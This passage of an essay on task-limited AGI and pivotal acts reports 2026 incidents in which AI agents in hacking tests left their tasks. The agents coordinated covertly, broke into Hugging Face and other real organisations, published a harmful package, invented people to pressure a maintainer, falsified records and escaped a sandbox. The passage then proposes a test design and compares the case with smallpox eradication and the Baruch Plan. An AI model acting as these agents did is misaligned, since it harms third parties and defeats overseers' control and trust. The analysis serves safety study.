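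The first three tasks are useful, but even together they are not enough to end the risk. That would also require deciding which faults matter in more capable systems, when those systems are safe, and what will stop other developers. Those decisions are hard to check, and they are the ones where a mistake could be fatal. Securing software comes closest to an exception, since a proof is valid whoever wrote it, but it protects people from only some kinds of attack.

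People may be able to turn some research problems into tasks that agents can work on. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of each new generation of AI from information about earlier ones. Researchers could score its predictions on existing generations, whose faults they already know. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would use a few examples of a newly discovered fault to build a realistic test for it. Agents could then work on a fault that nobody had expected, provided someone had survived it and recognised it.

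Shadow evaluations could do something similar for conceptual work. Developers could ask an AI questions about alignment that people had already answered without publishing the answers, and see how often it made a convincing mistake. Each question would take experts months of work, and an AI that suspected a test might behave better than usual. The results would also cover only questions within human reach. But people with several years to run these evaluations would have much better grounds for trusting or rejecting the AI's answers to harder questions than a developer with a two-month lead.

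## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their tasks

The third test for a candidate task is whether developers can keep the system safe, which depends partly on whether it stays within the task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond a task and acted against real people or organisations. The agents were all taking tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards.

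### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The instructions prohibited other methods, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

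About 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave each other messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. On 11 July, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

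Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

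Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. But according to METR's August report, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had no need to steal it. They had read a published description of the test, however, and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60% of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI classified the agents' motives, and the two categories overlap.

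OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks before they attacked Hugging Face.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none did.

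METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records. They could not rule out that the model had misreported some records. The agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small trials that were easy to spot.

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Each model had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look, and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding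 between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. The model had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

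The earliest of these cases dates from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief about where they were. That explanation fits the research model well but fits Opus 4.7 poorly, since Opus 4.7 continued after it no longer held that belief. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that the attack in its own case was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

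### The institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI asked the agents to solve a security challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access and did not tell them what they must not do with it. In ten of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI does not yet know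 to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

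Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the AISI agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but the statements from these outside companies are hard to reconcile with that.

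### A release that OpenAI shelved

Alarms and searches of old records revealed the July incidents, but OpenAI found a later problem through internal tests before release. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

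The decision is some evidence that a developer will give up a release over this kind of failure. It also suggests that the failure is hard to remove through training. OpenAI had said in August that it was building new alignment work into its next generation of models, and if GPT-6.1 Astra benefited from that work, the work was not enough. "Not reliably" could mean one failure in ten tasks or one in a thousand, a difference that would matter a lot in a project with thousands of tasks.

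### How often nothing went wrong

Most agents in all three sets of tests did not exceed their tasks. The rate among agents that had a clear opportunity to do so is more informative, because an agent that never finds an opportunity has not shown that it would not take one.

| Tests | Overstepped, out of all runs | Where there was a clear opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack |
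| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs | Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising a real target; the research model stopped in its one run |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | All runs had internet access: 9 of 43 with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, none of 44 with the other five models |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its AISI runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The other models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out occasional overstepping. If they overstepped 5% of the time, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

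The counts also treat connected events as separate ones. Most of AISI's 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 700 agents at Hugging Face took part in a single attack. But The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI had tested for cheating did cheat.

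### Wide means from a narrow goal

Yudkowsky's argument predicts roughly this pattern. The agents had a very narrow goal, and they pursued it by acquiring internet access, passwords, allies and control of other people's servers, all of which would be useful for almost any goal. Nobody told AISI's agent to deceive anyone, but it used deception because that seemed to help with the task.

OpenAI's agents also behaved much like the broomstick that keeps adding water to a full cauldron. They already had the flag, but their success depended on a judgement they could not observe, so they could always do more to make success more likely. The task had a single correct answer and a natural stopping point, but neither limited their effort.

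Because the testers had asked for hacking, attacking a third party was arguably only a short step beyond the task, and an AI working on a theorem would have much further to go. But OpenAI also describes an attack during an ordinary programming job. To get a better score, an agent whose task was to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and submitted that.

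Other behaviour fits the prediction less well. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, and some stopped working on their own tasks altogether. A system that cared only about its own flag would not have done either. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Both this communication and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

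Different training might remove these habits if training produced them. But if they follow from pursuing any difficult goal competently, as Yudkowsky thinks, developers would have to train against the same competence that makes the system useful. The July records cannot show which explanation is correct, because the agents had both the training and the difficult goal.

The cooperation is worrying for a plan made of many bounded tasks, whichever explanation is correct. Each agent had a small, separate task, but together they ran a large project that no person had assigned. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had written "GO" on the message board.

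### Faulty settings and missing limits

The incidents can also be read as weak evidence about task-limited AGI, because nobody had tried to build one. The agents were general ones that had learned to earn high scores. OpenAI's agents had no safe way to give up on an impossible task, and nothing made them settle for a good enough result. Arbital's fix for the broomstick includes a rule that does this, along with limits on effort and side effects.

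The testers had also removed protections included in the versions customers use. OpenAI later found that adding the software and instructions that surround its public product could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both figures come from the company responsible, which by then knew what to look for.

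Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that join an attack may be too small, because a single agent started the main message board. If 700 of 20,000 agents joined the attack, the share was 3.5%, and a hundredth of that would still be seven agents.

Poor setup only partly excuses these incidents, because people would also have to set up and run a task-limited AGI. Two leading AI companies and a government institute that specialises in testing AI all made serious mistakes within a few months. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Such mistakes are at least easier to correct than a system's aims, and all three organisations have since announced tighter controls and closer monitoring.

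The failures were survivable and researchers could study them afterwards, which supports Christiano's view that developers can learn about misbehaviour before it becomes fatal. But the outcome was partly luck. A large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. In AISI's runs, the difference between failure and success was sometimes small and depended on someone being alert. METR also found that the agents rarely seemed to try to hide from people, so a system that did try would probably have been harder to catch.

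Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model stopped without being told to, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend. Mythos 5, which was newer than Opus 4.7, overstepped most often in AISI's runs.

### A fair test of task-limited design

A fair test would give the same tasks to two versions of one model. The first would be an ordinary agent trained to get the highest score it can. The second would have the limits that advocates of task-limited AGI ask for: a point at which the result is good enough to stop, a fixed budget of effort, a list of the systems it may touch, and credit for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of such credit in training. The tasks should include both hacking challenges and work that might help end the acute risk period, such as repairing software or proving it secure.

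Researchers would then randomly vary whether the task is solvable, whether the instructions forbid leaving the task or don't mention it, and whether the agent works alone or receives messages urging it to join a forbidden project. Every agent would have a tempting way out, leading to a decoy inside a sealed network. If the limited version overstepped only when other agents urged it to, for example, developers would know to concentrate on isolating agents or training them to distrust such messages.

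The researchers would also have to measure how much useful work each version completed, because an agent that gives up immediately will never overstep but will also do nothing useful. They would need to keep the records where the agents could not alter them, and let outsiders judge the results.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare oversteps must be. If none occurs in *n* independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. A project of 10,000 potentially catastrophic tasks would need a rate of one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to show. Chen and colleagues' research agents cost $4 an hour. At that price, three million one-hour runs would cost about $12 million, which a large developer could afford.

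Money would not make the runs independent or realistic, though. Copies of one model share the same flaws. Mythos 5 misidentified the real internet as a simulation, and another model might behave well only because it detected signs of a test. Developers would also have to repeat the runs for each more capable model. The sealed network would have to hold every time, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

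## Historical cases of decisive feats and of bought time

Tests on AI agents can show whether a system stays within its task, but not whether finishing the task would make the world safer. To judge that, people on both sides of the dispute turn to history, asking whether a single technical feat has ever ended a danger and whether people who gained time before a danger arrived used it well.

### The tools that made smallpox eradication possible

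The eradication of smallpox is the best example of a decisive feat. The disease killed 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, and nobody has caught it naturally since 1977.

Two inventions made the eradication of smallpox possible. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute developed a practical way to mass-produce freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive for more than a month at 37°C and so reach tropical villages. In 1966, vaccinators began using a forked needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose. D. A. Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's eradication campaign, says in an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), that people could learn to use the needle in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day, and that more than 95% of the vaccinations worked. At that rate,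 1,000 vaccinators could cover 100 million people in 200 days.

Developing each invention was a bounded task with easily tested results, the kind of work an AI could plausibly do. In some places the inventions were almost enough to eliminate smallpox. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated it with good vaccine before they had set up a system for tracking outbreaks.

But the better vaccine took a long time to reach everyone. More than 40 laboratories were making smallpox vaccine when the campaign began, and only a few used Collier's method. Henderson estimates that in 1967 perhaps 80% or more of the vaccines intended for the campaign were seriously substandard. His team had a production manual written, sent experts to help the laboratories and arranged independent testing, while UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines. All the vaccine met the standard by 1973, well over a decade after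 Collier's invention. A safer way of training AI that spread this slowly would do little good if rivals caught up within two years.

### Finding every case

In the largest countries, eliminating the disease took a method called surveillance and containment as well as good vaccine. Health workers reported every case, and a small team went to the area, vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for further cases. This can stop an outbreak without vaccinating a whole country.

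The method worked because smallpox is unusually easy to detect. It causes a distinctive rash, and people without symptoms do not pass it on. In Indonesia, one worker could find outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it. A secret AI project has no such visible sign, which is why proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and data centres.

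Smallpox was a visible disease, but finding every case still took an enormous search. In India, 130,000 health workers periodically searched whole states, eventually visiting every house within ten days. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came little more than 18 months after the first of these searches. The campaign also had to work in Somalia, where officials refused to report cases until they had become epidemics, and in Ethiopia during a civil war.

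People who know the campaign well disagree about what mattered most. A tribute to Henderson, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, calls containment "vastly better" than indiscriminate mass vaccination. Henderson thought the heat-stable vaccine and the needle were even more critical. Evidence from the four East African countries supports his view, but India's experience suggests that a good vaccine achieves much less when nobody knows where the disease is. Most countries used both containment and the vaccine, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

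### Cooperation between rivals, and luck

The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox within its borders by 1936, but the disease kept coming back from neighbouring countries. In *Re-assessing the Foundations* (2020), Bhattacharya and Campani describe how Soviet delegates used this experience to argue for worldwide eradication in 1958. The delegates said eradication was the only way for governments to spend less on protecting their people, and they offered 25 million doses of vaccine. In the terms used for AI, Soviet vaccination had bought time, and the country had to keep paying for it because only worldwide eradication could end the risk.

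The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. According to the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the United States provided nearly all the international help for western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent very large quantities of vaccine to several Asian countries and some to Africa.

Smallpox was an unusually easy subject for the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate on. Neither country gained from smallpox in the other, and neither had to give up a weapon or an industry. Even so, the campaign nearly failed to start. Four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease had failed, including a malaria campaign that cost more than $2.5 billion. In 1966 the World Health Assembly voted on a ten-year smallpox plan costing $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60.

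Henderson traces some of that support to an accident. An American trial of a measles vaccine in what is now Burkina Faso made neighbouring governments want the vaccine too. American health officials thought these countries could never afford to keep up measles vaccination, so they proposed adding smallpox vaccine, which cost only a cent or two a dose. They asked for $35 million to cover 18 countries, and to their surprise President Johnson agreed. Those 18 countries then backed the worldwide plan.

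Money remained short throughout. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, reports that donated vaccine was continually scarce and that a few million more dollars never came. One participant, writing in Healio (2013), thought that the campaign had succeeded "by a very narrow margin" and that political events outside its control could have ended it several times. The same writer says that the failure of malaria eradication reduced support for international health work, which almost defeated the smallpox proposal. A failed attempt at a decisive feat can therefore make the next attempt harder. If an AI project promised to make the world safe and failed, governments might be less willing to support a better one.

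Historians also question whether a few people with a new tool eradicated smallpox. Bhattacharya and Campani object to accounts in which American experts arrive in the mid-1960s and teach everyone else what to do. They show that governments had been negotiating about smallpox since 1948, and argue that progress between 1958 and 1967 made the later campaign possible. The campaign's leaders disagreed about basic facts. Henderson recalled that the head of the World Health Organization opposed eradication, while Isao Arita, who later ran the smallpox unit, described him defending it.

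A worldwide vote had authorized the smallpox eradication campaign, but vaccinators still had to deal with people who had not consented. Bhattacharya and Campani credit the historian Paul Greenough with pioneering research on the use of force in South Asia and the often powerful resistance to it. In *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (2008), Bhattacharya argues that local communities influenced both how such campaigns worked and when they finished.

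The eradication of smallpox has lasted almost fifty years and takes far less work to maintain than vaccinating everyone would. It is not quite secure, because some laboratories have kept strains of the virus and terrorists might use it as a weapon. Eradication therefore came close to ending the danger for good, but it required two decades of work by most of the world's governments in addition to the vaccine and the needle.

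### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States once had the kind of lead that Yudkowsky imagines for the first developer of AGI. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own about four years later, in 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted that the lead would last no more than three or four years.

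The United States tried to negotiate rather than use its bombs to stop the Soviet programme. In March 1946, a government committee published a plan for international control of atomic energy, written largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. The financier Bernard Baruch adapted it and presented it to the United Nations in June. Under the plan, other countries would accept intrusive inspections, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

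Baruch made one major change, which was to add enforcement, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The committee had deliberately left it out because it did not want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded that punishment for violations be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Five days after his speech, the Soviet Union proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from being adopted.

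Stalin had probably made up his mind before Baruch changed the plan, so the change was probably not the main reason the Soviets rejected it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before there was any plan to reject. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but perhaps mainly to answer American criticism. The Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

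Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so this judgement rests mostly on American evidence.

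The order of the steps was itself a problem. Inspectors could have checked whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, but nobody could check whether the United States would later keep its promise. Suppose the Soviet leaders had valued a world without atomic bombs at 1, a world in which both countries had them at 0.6, and a world in which only the United States had them at 0. They would then have accepted the plan only if they thought the chance of the Americans keeping their promise was above 60%. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, Stalin put that chance close to zero. The leading AI developer would face the same difficulty if it asked its rivals to submit to inspection first and offered to share its power later, and better inspections of the rivals would not solve it.

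### What the four years were worth

A monopoly counts as a delay here because it postpones the day when a rival has the weapon. The United States used most of its nuclear monopoly badly. The physicist Niels Bohr had raised the danger of an arms race with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but the United States did not present a plan until almost a year after its first test. The main negotiations failed within about six more months. Further talks during the remaining two and a half years of the monopoly produced no agreement.

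This supports the view that a delay is worth little without a second plan, and suggests that the plan should be ready before the delay begins. It does not show that the delay was worthless, because nobody knows what would have happened if both countries had acquired the bomb in 1945, at the end of a world war.

The most useful agreements came after the lead had gone. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which carried out partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests as one lesson for AI that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. That seems right, but partial measures might not be enough for AI. A world with several nuclear powers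 can survive for decades, while Yudkowsky argues that a world with several unaligned AGIs could not.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Most of them suggest that an agreement on AI would be harder to reach or enforce.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI, as they saw it in 2021 | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
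| Economic value | Unclear | Already large, with much more to come | Harder |
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Perhaps none before governments have to act | Harder |
| Checking from outside | Tests and missile deployments are easier to detect | Fewer outward signs | Harder |
| Value of getting further ahead | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit | Harder |
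| Relations between the great powers | Incompatible systems and little information about each other | More in common and better informed | Easier |

The AI incidents of 2026 have weakened the point about visible harm, though they did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima. The point about levelling off may matter most. A country that can already retaliate gains little from another hundred nuclear bombs and can accept a limit, but one that expects every improvement in AI to bring more power has no similar stopping point.

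### Time gained by sabotage

A government can also try to gain time by damaging a rival's equipment, as the creators of the Stuxnet worm did in Iran. According to the engineer who compared Stuxnet with burning GPUs, its creators knew exactly which machines they were attacking and apparently had the resources of two governments, but destroyed only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges.

Losing a tenth of its machines does not delay a programme much. A job that would take 24 months with all of them takes about 26.7 months with nine-tenths, even if nobody replaces the rest. The owner would also lose time looking for the cause and repairing the damage, so the delay could be longer. But a government could shorten it by replacing the machines quickly, and one that felt threatened might build more than it had planned.

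Stuxnet's creators also targeted only one kind of machine in one country. An attack on all rival AI hardware would have to reach equipment of many designs at almost the same time, before the owners of the surviving machines could protect them.

### The argument about gain-of-function research

Opponents of relying on governments often cite the lack of a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, as Wentworth did when replying to Critch in 2022. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, arguing that this should be vastly easier than Critch's plans for AI.

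The lack of a ban is weaker evidence if few people pushed for one than if a determined campaign had failed. One participant had heard people talk vaguely about a ban as practice for banning dangerous AI, but recalled that leading biosecurity experts were not very focused on it, perhaps because they saw easier ways to reduce the danger. The participant was not sure of this recollection, and thought the people interested in a practice run should seriously discuss with the biosecurity experts whether it was worthwhile.

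Someone also objected to the suggestion that governments would react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them, saying that COVID-19 had strained both the American and Chinese states and that a much deadlier disease would strain them more. This weakens the suggestion but does not refute it, because a pandemic does not usually replace the government.

Another biological example, from a defender of pivotal acts, is a harmless virus that would make everyone immune to all other viruses. The defender thought that anyone able to release it obviously should, because official approval and distribution would take at least a decade and probably several, and many people would die in the meantime. The smallpox campaign supports that estimate, since 19 years passed between the Soviet proposal for it and the last natural case. But the campaign could test its vaccine, correct bad batches and change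 its methods in India when they failed. Someone who released the virus could not correct a mistake, and the defender avoids this problem only by assuming that the virus works perfectly.

### Whether precedent matters

In the discussion of Raemon's post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a critic of the term challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years. The critic thought a smooth path to a good future with AI was quite possible. For example, developers might find that aligned systems also perform better, and so have a growing reason to work on alignment. The critic expected that such forces could become strong enough without any single event that looked decisive at the time, but did not claim that this example alone would be enough.

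A defender of pivotal acts replied that the lack of earlier ones was very weak evidence against them, because AGI would be new and the small effects of earlier technologies wouldn't make its effect small. The defender added that if people must either carry out a pivotal act or die, it doesn't matter how rare such acts have been.

The reply is correct if those are the only choices, but the critic denies that they are. History cannot settle that question either, because a danger that killed everyone for lack of decisive action would have left nobody to record it. Another participant in the wider argument complained that anyone can find a pattern by choosing the right technology. For example, someone could cite the Wright brothers as evidence that experts are too cautious, or the absence of flying cars as evidence that enthusiasts are too hopeful.

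People discuss smallpox eradication because it succeeded, but it was the only success among the five eradication campaigns begun by 1967. In 1980, three months after smallpox was officially declared gone, Henderson told a conference on which disease to eradicate next that he saw no suitable candidate. In his later interview he allowed one exception, guinea worm, but the campaign against it was by then 13 years past its target date.

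Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a better use of such cases. They treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they look mainly at how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way. The objection that AGI is unlike any earlier technology applies less to this kind of evidence, because the governments reacting to the prospect of AGI will be much like those of 1946 and will still wonder whether a rival means to keep its promises. The evidence stops being useful once an AI can overpower those governments.

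Raemon was open to people dropping the term "pivotal act" if they found it unhelpful. He cared more about asking how a plan would end the acute risk period, because many vaguely helpful plans would not do so even if people carried out all of them. Henderson took a similar approach to the smallpox campaign. Health programmes usually counted vaccinations, but he adopted the slogan "Target Zero" and had his staff count the remaining cases.
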